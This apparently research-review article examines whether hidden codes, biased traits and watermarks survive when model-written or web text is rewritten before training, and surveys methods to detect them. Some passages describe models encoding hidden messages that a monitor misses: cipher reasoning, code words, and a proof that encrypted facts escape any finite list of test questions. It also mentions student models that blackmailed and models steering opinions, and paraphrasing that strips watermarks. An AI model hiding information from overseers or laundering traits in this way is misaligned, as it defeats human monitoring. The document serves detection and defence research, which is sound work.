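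Some signals in meaning are also false or unfair, and a corrective rewrite could fix those. One of the loan codes added concerns about matters that weren't in the application. The rewriting model saw only the summary, so it couldn't tell that these concerns were invented. If it had also seen the application, it could have deleted them. Generating a new summary from the application would remove the first model's choices altogether, but also any benefit from its work.

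### Choosing the comparison reader

The gap depends on the comparison reader, since a more capable reader may find something that the text hides from a weaker one. In the coin-flip experiment, the gap shrank when the researchers made the comparison reader think longer about the trace, because it worked out the code words more often. A large gap against a weak reader therefore doesn't show that the text would fool a better monitor.

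One reader can be more accurate than another even when the text contains no code. Suppose a text contains an honest but faint clue to a yes-or-no question. A reader that weighs the clue properly might be right 69% of the time, while one that always answers "yes" is right 50% of the time. That 19-point gap comes entirely from a difference in skill. The researchers recommend trying several comparison readers of different ability. If the gap persists against the strongest, a code becomes a more likely explanation than a difference in skill.

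A newer model isn't always a better comparison reader. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and tested whether other models could extract a secret from it. On text from the most heavily trained version, an ordinary GPT-4.1 missed 20% of the information that the receiver could use, while GPT-5 missed all of it. GPT-5 often returned an empty answer, perhaps because its safety training discourages it from working with disguised text. Part of its gap therefore reflects refusal to answer rather than inability to decode the cipher.

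Unfamiliar style can have a similar effect. With one of the formatting codes in the loan test, the comparison reader was right only 48% of the time, partly because the summaries were longer and more hesitant than those it had trained on. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%. About a third of the original 52-point gap came from style rather than the code.

If the garage company finds a gap of only two points after rewriting, it knows that its current second model can't make much use of what is left of the code. A later, more capable model, or the same one after training on rewritten summaries, might be able to use more.

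### Choosing the question

A gap of zero also doesn't mean that a summary is fair. In another loan experiment, the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model to write warmly about applicants of one nationality and coldly about those of another. An untrained copy predicted the biased decisions from these summaries as well as the trained model did, at 88%. The gap was zero because any capable reader could pick up the tone. The bias still determined most of the decisions, and a paraphrase that preserved the tone would pass the bias on. A company worried about fairness would have to test the decisions as well as look for secret codes.

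The result also depends on which question the readers try to answer. If the company tests only whether its summaries reveal complaints, it will miss a code for the customer's age. Even with the right question, the test can find no gap if it leaves out information that the receiver will have. Suppose the hidden bit is 1 if the customer has complained and the file number is odd, or if neither is true, and 0 otherwise. If half of all file numbers are odd, regardless of complaints, the bit alone reveals nothing about complaints, so a test without file numbers would find no gap. But in normal use the second model also sees the file number and can combine it with the bit to determine whether the customer has complained.

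The researchers prove that no finite list of questions can catch every hidden message. The sender only has to choose a fact unrelated to every question and encrypt it with a key that the receiver shares. Adding questions still helps, because a message escapes only if it is no use in answering any of them. The company should start with questions about the facts that would do the most harm if the second model knew them, and give both readers everything that the second model sees in normal use.

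## Harmful web text rewritten for pretraining

In the earlier cases, a language model wrote the original text. Developers can also rewrite text that people wrote, including the text used for pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly web pages, and picks up grammar, facts and attitudes from it. Some of those pages are racist, fraudulent or violent. Developers usually filter out the worst of them and later fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests.

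For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a small model rewrite many harmful web pages, then pretrained new models on the result. They worried that deleting the pages would remove facts a model should learn, such as the history of the Holocaust. They also argue that later fine-tuning suppresses what a model learned in pretraining without removing it, so harmful subjects should appear in a suitable context from the start.

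People wrote most of the originals, so this is not a test of a misaligned source model. But the rewriting was on a far larger scale than in the other cases. It produced more than 100 billion tokens, or roughly 75 billion words, while the *Phantom Transfer* experiments used 52,000 short answers.

### Scoring and rewriting the pages

The researchers first scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). GPT-4o-mini scored a sample using a detailed rubric. Two cheaper classifiers, one of them Qwen2.5-7B, then scored the pretraining data, and each page received the higher of their two scores. Taking the higher score catches more harmful pages but also misjudges more harmless ones.

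Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. Pages that scored 4 or 5 contained worse material, such as slurs, threats and instructions for crimes. The researchers turned these pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. Llama then turned the conversations into short articles with a moral lesson. The researchers call these articles moral education data.

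The threshold for rewriting was low. A page could score 1 for a mild swear word, or 2 for briefly mentioning political or religious beliefs, or for giving mild medical advice without a disclaimer. Much of what Llama rewrote was probably not harmful in any ordinary sense.

Llama's instructions were to present each page to middle-school pupils in a randomly chosen format, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between parent and child. It had to keep all the core ideas, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. An early version of the instructions was to summarize each page without explicit details, and the resulting rewrites left out too much.

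One original is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page describes where the bodies of the three Black victims are in the picture and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child who has seen the picture asks a parent about it. The parent calls lynchings "a very painful part of our history" and links them to racism and a lack of respect for people who are different.

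The rewrite makes it clear that lynching was wrong, which the original page does not. But Maini and colleagues print only the opening of a longer conversation, and that excerpt omits the city, the year, the number of victims and the trade in souvenirs. The child also describes people "hanging from trees", but the original doesn't mention trees, and the mob in Duluth used a light pole.

### What the rewriting contributed

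To measure safety, the researchers gave each model harmful requests from four standard collections, and a judge model decided whether each response complied. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the tested model complied with. Immediately after safety fine-tuning, this rate was near zero for every model. The researchers therefore trained each model further on school maths problems, because such training often weakens safety even though the problems are unrelated to safety.

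The table gives the attack success rates after the maths training, along with scores on ordinary benchmarks. The models have 1.7 billion weights. TriviaQA, one of the nine benchmarks in the average, tests general knowledge.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Benchmark average | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages, not rewritten | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
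| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | not reported | not reported |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 percentage points compared with deleting the unsafe pages, and by 5.2 points compared with leaving everything in. The paper's main result is a much larger fall, from 38.8% to 8.4%. Most of that came from the refusals, the moral education data and a tagging method, in which the researchers marked unsafe passages with a special tag during pretraining, then had the model avoid continuations likely to lead to the tag.

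Deletion raised the attack success rate by 5 points. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This resembles Epifano's finding that correcting bad medical answers did more good than deleting them. In both studies, though, part of the benefit may come from the rewriting model's tone. Llama's rewrites often feature patient adults explaining things responsibly, and a student model might become more cautious after training on such text about any subject. Pretraining a model on harmless pages rewritten in the same formats would have helped separate the effect of tone from the effect of rewriting harmful content.

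Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested the released models in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* and found that the refusals produced by rewriting without the other measures were also easy to undo.

The benchmark averages hardly changed, but they are a weak test of whether facts survived. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the models scored between 27% and 29%, barely better than guessing. TriviaQA is more informative because the model has to produce the answer itself. The TriviaQA score fell by 0.6 points when the researchers deleted the unsafe pages and by another 1.6 when they added the rewrites, which were supposed to preserve facts. The loss is small and might not appear in another training run. One possible reason for it is that a conversation written for twelve-year-olds has fewer facts per page than the text it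 displaces.

### When the rewriting should begin

A model might benefit from learning ordinary language before it learns about harmful subjects. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this while keeping the data and model size the same. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe pages only. The rewritten pages and refusals entered the mixture at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

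With ordinary text generation, the models that started training on the new material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, both before and after safety fine-tuning. Of the models tested before fine-tuning, the one trained only on safe pages was the least safe. After the additional maths training, starting at 20% worked best. When the researchers used the tags to steer generation, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked better, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant.

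A later start also means less rewritten text, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues note that more rewritten text did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing matters separately. The spread they report for ordinary generation comes from sampling each model's answers five times, so it doesn't show how much the results would differ in a second pretraining run. Pretraining one model took 32 high-end processors about a week. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rewritten pages from that of the refusals.

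| Start of rewritten pages and refusals | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| After 20% (120 billion tokens) | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| After 60% (360 billion tokens) | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% |

Here the rewritten text seems to have helped with general knowledge, the opposite of the first study's result. But a model trained only on safe pages scored 34.6% on TriviaQA in the first study and 6.0% in this one, so the two tests can't have been the same. Sam and colleagues gave the models no example questions and answers, so a model trained on many conversations may have scored better simply because it had learned how to answer questions. Without TriviaQA, the averages for starting at the beginning and never starting differ by only 0.2 points.

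### Facts, endorsement and instructions

Suppose someone boasts in a forum post about rolling back a car's odometer before selling it, and explains how. A good rewrite would keep the fact that sellers cheat buyers this way. It would drop the boast, which endorses the fraud, and the steps, which help someone commit it.

The evidence on endorsement and instructions is indirect. Maini and colleagues counted how often phrases from a long list of harmful ones appeared before and after rewriting, and found far fewer afterwards. They didn't aim for zero, because a warning about a crime has to name it. The count therefore can't distinguish a warning from a recommendation. The lower attack success rate is better evidence that the rewrites don't encourage harm, although it measures the student rather than the text.

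An ordinary paraphrase would not have been enough. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted various kinds of text in web pages and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia. Harmful answers to questions survived in 70% of the pages, while strings of random characters did in about 1%. In the earlier cases, too, paraphrasing destroyed codes in the wording but kept dangerous advice.

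Claims that one company was better than its rival survived in 65.3% of the pages. The rest disappeared, although the paraphraser had no instruction to remove anything. True facts may disappear less often, because the planted claims stood in for readers' comments, which a model might treat as clutter. A surviving claim could also get past the safety scoring, since the rubric measures offence and danger, and a polite falsehood about two car makers is neither offensive nor obviously dangerous.

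Maini and colleagues did not check the rewrites' facts against the originals. Research on rewriting for quality has a closer substitute for that check. *Recycling the Web* (2025) compared models trained on good web pages with models trained on the same kind of pages plus rewritten ones. In models with seven billion weights, adding the rewrites raised accuracy on a set of world knowledge tests from 51.3% to 54.3%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 26.6% by one measure and from 36.1% to 40.6% by another. Models with three billion weights also improved on all three measures.

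These results make it unlikely that errors introduced by the rewriting outweighed its benefits. They don't show how common the errors were, because a student can learn that Paris is the capital of France from a thousand correct pages despite a few wrong ones. The student is more likely to learn errors about rare facts. If only three pages in the collection describe the Duluth lynchings and Llama adds trees to one of them, only two other pages can correct the error.

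### Slant from a small rewriting model

Llama-3.1-8B tends to exaggerate danger. Maini and colleagues considered Llama models for scoring pages, but the models often gave a 4 or 5 to text that human reviewers scored 0. Llama-3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The researchers chose another model for the final scoring but kept Llama-3.1-8B for the rewriting. It may therefore have added warnings to many pages that didn't need them, especially because it was instructed to look for sensitive ideas.

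Political slant is a more serious possibility, because a brief mention of politics could be enough to send a page for rewriting. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured the slant that nine models, including Llama-3.1-8B, added to people's social media posts when told to edit them while preserving each writer's voice and meaning. A group of classifiers scored every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after editing. The researchers left out edits that reversed the writer's position, so the main results cover only changes of degree.

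Nearly every model shifted posts in a consistent direction on nearly every topic. Google's Gemma-3-12B made posts on feminism, abortion and climate change more favourable, and posts on atheism less so. The opinion a model gave when asked was a poor guide to how it would edit, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two. On atheism, the models gave favourable opinions but tended to make posts less favourable.

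To study how such edits spread through a social network, Tsirtsis and colleagues use a simple formula that also applies to a collection of web pages. If x is the opinion in the original, the opinion after editing is

f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν,

where ν is the opinion towards which the model pulls every text, and m, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the original opinion keeps. Suppose m is 0.9, ν is 0.7 and the original pages average 0.5. After rewriting, they average 0.52, and the differences of opinion between pages are a tenth smaller. Like the tilt towards "nearest", this would be invisible in a single page but would add up over a large collection.

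Editing a short post to sound better is a different task from turning a web page into a lesson, so the shift in the rewritten pages could be larger or smaller. Maini and colleagues have published the rewritten collection, and a researcher could score a sample of it against the original pages in the same way. This scoring would still miss hidden preferences like those in the dolphin experiment. The student had different starting weights from Llama, which makes such transfer less likely, but it was also trained on far more of Llama's output than any student in those experiments.

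### Deleting dangerous knowledge instead

Some researchers think that a model shouldn't learn dangerous facts at all, even with a warning. If a model has learned how to do something dangerous, its good behaviour depends on it refusing to help, and anyone who can download its weights can train it to stop refusing. A rewrite that keeps every core idea still teaches the model the dangerous facts, so people can recover them this way.

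The best evidence for this view comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed biology text that could help someone cause harm. On a four-option multiple-choice test of such knowledge, one filtered model scored 33.9%, compared with 43.6% for an unfiltered model. It scored only one point lower than the unfiltered model on general knowledge. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards could.

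The researchers also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite biology papers as plausible or nonsensical misinformation, which they mixed into the training data of filtered models. This did not clearly work better than deletion alone, and it often raised scores on the test. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to guess better.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also calls filtering "a safer option" while safeguards added after pretraining remain unreliable, but acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another case of removal, in which the developers of a current model deleted or redacted sexual content and sensitive personal information before pretraining.

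The main objection to deleting harmful text is that the model will encounter it later anyway, without context, in a user's message or a search result. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They reply that a person who can find the passage could read it without a model's help. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful topics, stopped the models from using the passage. But no combination of safeguards worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

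The objection is stronger for attitudes than for technical knowledge. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models pretrained with some toxic text were more toxic at first but easier to correct, although too much toxic text could reverse this advantage. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a model from the *Safety Pretraining* project that had trained on filtered data. It was only slightly harder to retrain to be harmful than an unfiltered model, and much easier to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples.

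The two lines of research suggest that deletion works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which need no special knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, and the two lines of research used different models, data and tests, but it fits the results so far. If it is right, a developer should delete a laboratory protocol for a dangerous virus but rewrite the page about the lynching postcard.

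Maini and colleagues already do something similar with openly criminal instructions. They turn pages that score 4 or 5 into refusals, which removes most of the technical detail. Their rubric is less likely to catch dangerous science, because it gives points for slurs, threats, adult themes and encouragement of crime. A calmly written paper on how to alter a virus could score 0 and reach the student unchanged. Sam and colleagues, who use the same scores, acknowledge that the method probably needs more work to cover biological weapons and cyberattacks.

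## Tracing rewritten data to their source

Someone who found one of Llama-3.1-8B's rewritten lessons in another dataset might not be able to tell which web page it came from. That does no damage if the rewriting removed the harmful content. It is a bigger problem when the original came from a model whose traits can survive rewording, because a developer who doesn't know that the model was involved has no reason to check for those traits.

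Data laundering is rewriting that hides where a text came from while keeping what made its origin matter. *Data Laundering* (2024) used the term for a way of raising test scores in which one model passes illicit knowledge of a test to another through distillation, so that the second model's score looks legitimate. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies it to copyrighted text, where a company trains on rewrites of the text and can later claim that it never used the originals. In a rewriting pipeline, the origin matters because of the source model's traits.

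Laundering can also happen by accident. Suppose the garage company deletes the source model's drafts to save space, labels the archive "replies from our trusted model" and sells it to another company. The buyer can't tell from the label that another model wrote the drafts, even though nobody meant to hide it. Better records would have prevented this, but a deliberate launderer can falsify records, so an investigator has to find evidence in the text or in the models trained on it.

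A model usually predicts texts from its training data better than similar texts it hasn't seen, and several tests for unauthorised training rely on this. Li and colleagues show that rewriting the training data can greatly weaken these tests. They trained Llama-2 models on Wikipedia articles, either in their original wording or after GPT-4o had rewritten them in a lyrical style, and then ran five tests using the original articles. When the model had trained on the originals, the tests ranked a training article above an unused one 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 52% to 60% when it had trained on the lyrical versions and 50% for guessing.

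The evidence was still in the model, but the tests used the wrong wording. Li and colleagues therefore had another model rewrite the owner's articles in various styles, and searched for the style most familiar to the suspect model. Testing with articles in that style consistently improved detection. Turning an encyclopedia into lyrics is an extreme change, and an ordinary paraphrase might hide less.

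### What a watermark measures

A hidden preference is hard to trace because nobody knows in advance what pattern it leaves. A watermark is a known pattern that a developer adds to a model's text, so researchers can measure how much of it survives rewriting.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains watermarking with a sentence about cold weather, where "overcast" and "grey" would do equally well as the next word. A watermark makes the choice depend on a secret key and the few preceding words instead of the usual random number. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a long text match it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required AI providers in its market to mark generated content, and several large developers are adding watermarks.

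The arithmetic is easiest to follow for an older scheme called KGW. The key divides the vocabulary into "green" words and the rest, and the model receives a small push towards green ones. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of T words should contain about γT green words. For a text with G green words, the distance from that expectation, in standard errors, is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

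If half the vocabulary is green, a text of 1,000 words should have about 500 green words. If it has 560, then z is 60/15.8, or about 3.8, which would rarely happen by chance. The calculation is the same as for the tilt towards "nearest", except that the inspector knows which words to count and doesn't have to search through thousands of pairs.

### How much of the mark reaches a student

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a student model trained on watermarked text can reproduce the watermark in its own writing. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, cite p-values below 10⁻³⁰ from this work, even when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. The p-value is the probability that text from a student without the watermark would match the watermark's key this well by chance.

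Pan and colleagues then tested what happens when a standard paraphrasing model rewords the training text first. GLM-4-9b-chat wrote 200,000 watermarked questions and answers, and a student model built on Llama-7b trained on them. The table gives the median p-values for the student's writing. SynthID-Text is Google DeepMind's watermarking scheme, and Claude uses a version of it.

| Watermark | What sets the preferred words | Amount of student text | Trained on original wording | Trained on paraphrases |
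|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | The key alone | 3,000 tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 0.00001 |
| KGW | Key and previous token | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 0.0000001 |
| KGW | Key and previous two tokens | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text | The key alone | 3,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 |
| SynthID-Text | Key and previous token | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 |
| SynthID-Text | Key and previous two tokens | 1 million | 0.58 | 1.00 |

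In the first two rows, the mark is still clear after paraphrasing. The surplus of green words falls from about 19 standard errors to 4.3 in the first row and from about 19 to 5.2 in the second. Since the amount of text is the same, roughly a quarter of the surplus survived. In the other rows, there is little or no evidence of the mark after paraphrasing. A mark that depends on several neighbouring words is harder for the student to learn, and a paraphrase can break the link by changing just one of those words.

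These results depend on both the watermark and the detector. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) built a more sensitive detector. For each text, they calculate how a small, unwatermarked model's weights would have to change to make the text more likely. They average these changes over the suspect student's answers, and separately over fresh answers from the watermarked source model. They then subtract directions common to unwatermarked models and measure how closely the two averages align.

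They repeat this with 999 decoy keys that nobody used for the training text. If b of the decoys match the student at least as well as the real key does, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / 1,000.

The real key has to score higher than every decoy to reach the 0.001 threshold. At that threshold, the method detected 79% of 1,200 students when the mark depended on the shortest context, compared with 29% for the best earlier method. With the longest context, it detected 45%, compared with 1%. The students came from 24 different models, and the method mostly missed those that had failed to learn the task.

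The training text was step-by-step maths from a DeepSeek model. Chang and colleagues also had a Qwen model paraphrase this text, using three levels of instruction. The table shows the share of student models that the new detector flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Paraphrase before training | Shortest context | Middle | Longest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 100% | 100% | 90% |
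| Moderate | 33% | 15% | 5% |
| Aggressive | 13% | 15% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 15 or 20 student models, so in the last two rows only the 33% is clearly above the false-alarm rate. Students trained on paraphrased maths got more than 77% of school maths problems right, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the original wording. The rewriting therefore removed most of the evidence of the text's source while keeping the text useful for training.

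A missing watermark is poor evidence that the source model's traits are missing too. Watermarks depend on exact sequences of words, so rewriting could remove one from an archive whose choice of content still reflects the source model's slant.

*Asking Back* (2026) proposes marks carried by a model's conversational behavior rather than its wording. These might survive a faithful paraphrase better, but the paper's paraphrase test reworded the prompts given to the source model, not its answers.

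### The rewriting model's mark

If the rewriting model watermarks its output, the rewritten text will probably carry the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could give those drafts an AI signature. Anthropic expects translations to carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word, but says light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detectable.

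The mark also doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the underlying ideas, text or data may have another source. If the garage company's trusted model had a watermark, a buyer who tested the archive would find that model's mark but probably not the source model's, and might wrongly conclude that the trusted model had written everything. Students in the imitation experiment tended to make a similar mistake about themselves, identifying as the model that had produced the final words.

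Many buyers couldn't run the test, because Anthropic currently offers its detector only to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to some companies that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic's key also can't be used to detect another developer's watermark.

### Reworded test questions

Developers try to keep test questions out of training data, because a model that has seen them will score better than it deserves. They usually search for strings of words that appear in both. A search for copied text would miss this pair, though both questions have the same answer:

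- "A car travels 60 kilometres in 40 minutes. What is its average speed in kilometres per hour?"
- "Over two thirds of an hour, a driver covers 60 km. How fast is she going on average?"

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found that models trained on reworded questions from three well-known tests of knowledge, programming and maths scored as well on those tests as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Searches for matching strings missed many of the rewordings. They also raised false alarms, for instance when two different multiple-choice questions offered the same answers in the same order.

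The researchers had made those rewordings on purpose, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found accidental ones in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had worked hard to remove duplicates. Many items had the same meaning as a test question but different wording. Fine-tuning on a realistic number of them raised scores even on other questions from the same test.

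In controlled experiments, accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, rose by up to 22 percentage points, while the score on a comparison test stayed flat. The models had improved at MuSR but not at reasoning in general. The result was less clear for programming, where training on reworded questions from one test also improved scores on another.

Developers still rely on string matching. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, describes a search for documents that share a run of eight tokens with any of 208 tests. The developers removed the matches for the 18 tests whose results they report. They call contamination rare and give the highest rate as 0.026% of documents. This is good evidence about copied questions, but the search could miss reworded ones.

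Reworded test questions are a purer example of laundering than watermarked text, because the student benefits only from their meaning. *Soft Contamination* recommends using a small, openly available model to check whether two items mean the same thing. This works because the developer has a list of the test questions, but there is no such list of a source model's unknown traits.

### When models train on their own outputs

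Rewritten text rarely influences only one student model. The garage company's student will write its own replies, and someone may rewrite those and train another model on them. If each generation strengthened a trait a little, even a faint trait could eventually become a serious problem.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, without any rewriting in between. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They gave a model one of seven traits, including misalignment, flattery and a mystical tone they call bliss. The model answered open questions about personal dilemmas, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers. That copy then wrote the training data for the next copy. A judge model scored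 the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as growing if it rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth cycle or later.

Most traits stayed about the same or faded. With enough examples, the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. When the models wrote standalone documents instead of answers, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

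Growth was also hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but faded when it had trained on 26. The researchers repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same first model with different random seeds, and the trait never grew again. Flattery grew in five of ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the first model. Growth usually made the answers less coherent, and the superstitious model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

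The exception was preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. The researchers kept training the same model, treating its latest answers as preferred and the original model's answers as rejected. Traits grew under many settings, often with little loss of coherence. This growth mostly disappeared when each cycle started from the original model instead.

This makes runaway growth less likely in a chain of rewriting if each student starts from a fresh model and learns by imitation. Growth was rare even though the open questions should have made it easier. But the datasets were small, the models came from two families, and each trait had only 12 test questions. The traits were also often obvious in the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how long a hidden preference would last.

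A chain of rewriting also has an influence that the experiment lacked, because each rewriting model adds something of its own. The formula that Tsirtsis and colleagues used for edited opinions shows what could happen if the same model rewrote a text k times. If the original opinion is x₀, each pass keeps a share m of it, and the model pulls towards ν, the result is

xₖ = ν + mᵏ(x₀ − ν).

With m = 0.9, the original opinion keeps 35% of its weight after ten passes, and the other 65% comes from the rewriting model. Under this formula, the source model's slant fades while the rewriting model's builds up to a limit. Nobody has tested whether repeated rewriting follows it. A company that selected its favourite rewrites and kept training one model to prefer them would be closer to Roe and colleagues' exception and have more reason to worry about the slant growing.

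### Asking what instruction would explain the data

Filters that judge one answer at a time missed most of the *Phantom Transfer* data, so researchers have started testing whole datasets. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) look for an instruction that would make a model likely to write the dataset. If the source model wrote number sequences under the instruction "You love cats", the sequences should be slightly more probable under that instruction than under any other.

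Let s* be the true instruction and s a guess. The average surprise of the model when it reads the dataset under the guess is

L(s) = H + D(s*, s).

H is the randomness in the source model's answers and doesn't depend on the guess. D measures how much the model's probabilities under s differ from those under s*. It is never negative and is zero when the guess is right, so the true instruction gives the lowest surprise. This holds for an unlimited amount of unfiltered data. In practice, there are far too many possible instructions to try them all.

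The method, called SALVE, first uses a list of adjustable numbers in place of an instruction and tunes them to make the dataset as predictable as possible. It then asks the model to state its instructions in words. Because the reply is often vague, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict a sample of the data.

Hu and colleagues tried this on 10,000 number sequences for each of four animals, with five runs per animal. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One instruction recovered from the cat data described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The method that SALVE builds on succeeded in 7 of 20 runs, and seven other methods never succeeded.

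SALVE also identified the animal in data that had hardly changed a student. Two Llama students learned almost no preference from such data under standard training, but they learned it when the researchers trained only the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. A dataset can therefore carry a trait that doesn't show in the first student trained on it but does show in a later student trained differently.

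The method did worse when the researchers gave the source model its preference by altering the model's internal activity instead of instructing it. The method can also produce made-up content. It once produced an instruction never to say anything negative about people, followed by a remark about carbohydrates, from data that encouraged flattery.

SALVE has not been tried on paraphrased data, and the proof doesn't cover that case. After rewriting, an instruction such as "write like a careful editor" may explain the text best, and the source model's love of cats may add little to that explanation. In the closest test, the researchers used a small model to select, from ordinary preference data, 25,000 pairs of answers that fitted an instruction to be flattering or malicious. For most of the models they tried, SALVE recovered the theme in at least one run, even though the small model had not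 written the answers. This suggests that SALVE can find a signal in text written by others, but not that the signal would survive rewording.

### Looking for what several students share

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, compare several datasets from the same source model. They train a separate copy of one base model on each dataset and record how its weights change. Number sequences, code and news summaries teach different skills, but the source model's trait should shift every copy's weights in much the same direction.

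A simple average of the changes wouldn't find the trait, because the skills produce larger changes. The method, called STIFLE, therefore favours directions that vary little from one dataset to another. If Δ̄ is the average change and S is the table of how the changes vary together, its estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

S⁻¹Δ̄.

For independent directions, this means dividing the average movement in each direction by its variance. Suppose the copies move about 1 unit towards loving owls, with a variance of 0.01, and about 5 units towards writing neat lists, with a variance of 4. The average movement is mostly towards neat lists, but after the division, owls score about 100 and lists about 1.25.

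To find out what the direction means, the researchers exaggerated it and read what the model wrote. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with ten kinds of task, each time leaving out the task they were about to examine. When they exaggerated the direction strongly enough, the model mentioned the source model's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Removing a suitable amount of the direction eliminated the preference, and the student still did its task about as well as before.

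One of the tasks, summarising news stories, is a kind of rewriting. The model with the preference wrote the summaries, and filters removed references to the animal. A preference for whales appeared in nearly every answer the student gave, but one for giraffes didn't transfer at all. This resembles the dolphin experiment, because the model doing the rewriting had the trait. Egan and colleagues did not have a second model paraphrase the source model's text.

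If one trusted model had rewritten every dataset, its own traits would also push all the copies in the same direction, and STIFLE might find those instead. Finding them would still be useful to a developer but wouldn't identify the source model. STIFLE also returns a direction even when there is no trait, so someone has to interpret the result. The method could miss a trait that appears only in certain contexts, such as a backdoor.

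### Records and audits

A developer can keep records of every model that touched a text, test the source model, or test the student. Detection experiments support keeping records, though mostly indirectly. In the *Watermark Basins* tests, a detector with access to the student's weights found the mark in 53% to 55% of students after moderate paraphrasing when it used the source model's original text, and in 87% to 100% when it used the paraphrases the students had trained on. Chang and colleagues caution that such a result in a related test may show that the student has memorized its training text, not that the mark is in its weights generally. Either is useful for tracing data, but only someone who had kept the paraphrases could run the test with the higher detection rate.

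Records of rewritten data should include the text before and after each rewrite, the models' versions and instructions, and any models that only graded answers. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a mark can pass to a student through another model's scores, even if the student never sees that model's answers. STIFLE also needs records, because it works only if the developer knows which datasets came from the same model.

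A record of the data's source is useful only if it stays with the data. Anthropic attaches a signed label to supported files that Claude creates or processes, but converting the file or taking a screenshot can remove the label. Even a complete record can't establish whether a trait survived the rewrite, but developers can use it to identify which models to test.

One investigation of the source model can cover every dataset it wrote, and it may be quick if the developer already knows what to look for. But testing the source model is a less reliable guide to how the student model will behave. Roe and colleagues' results suggest that a student will seldom show a trait much more strongly than the model it imitates, but Engels and Nanda's student models blackmailed more often than the models that had written their answers. Testing the source model also misses anything the rewriting model adds.

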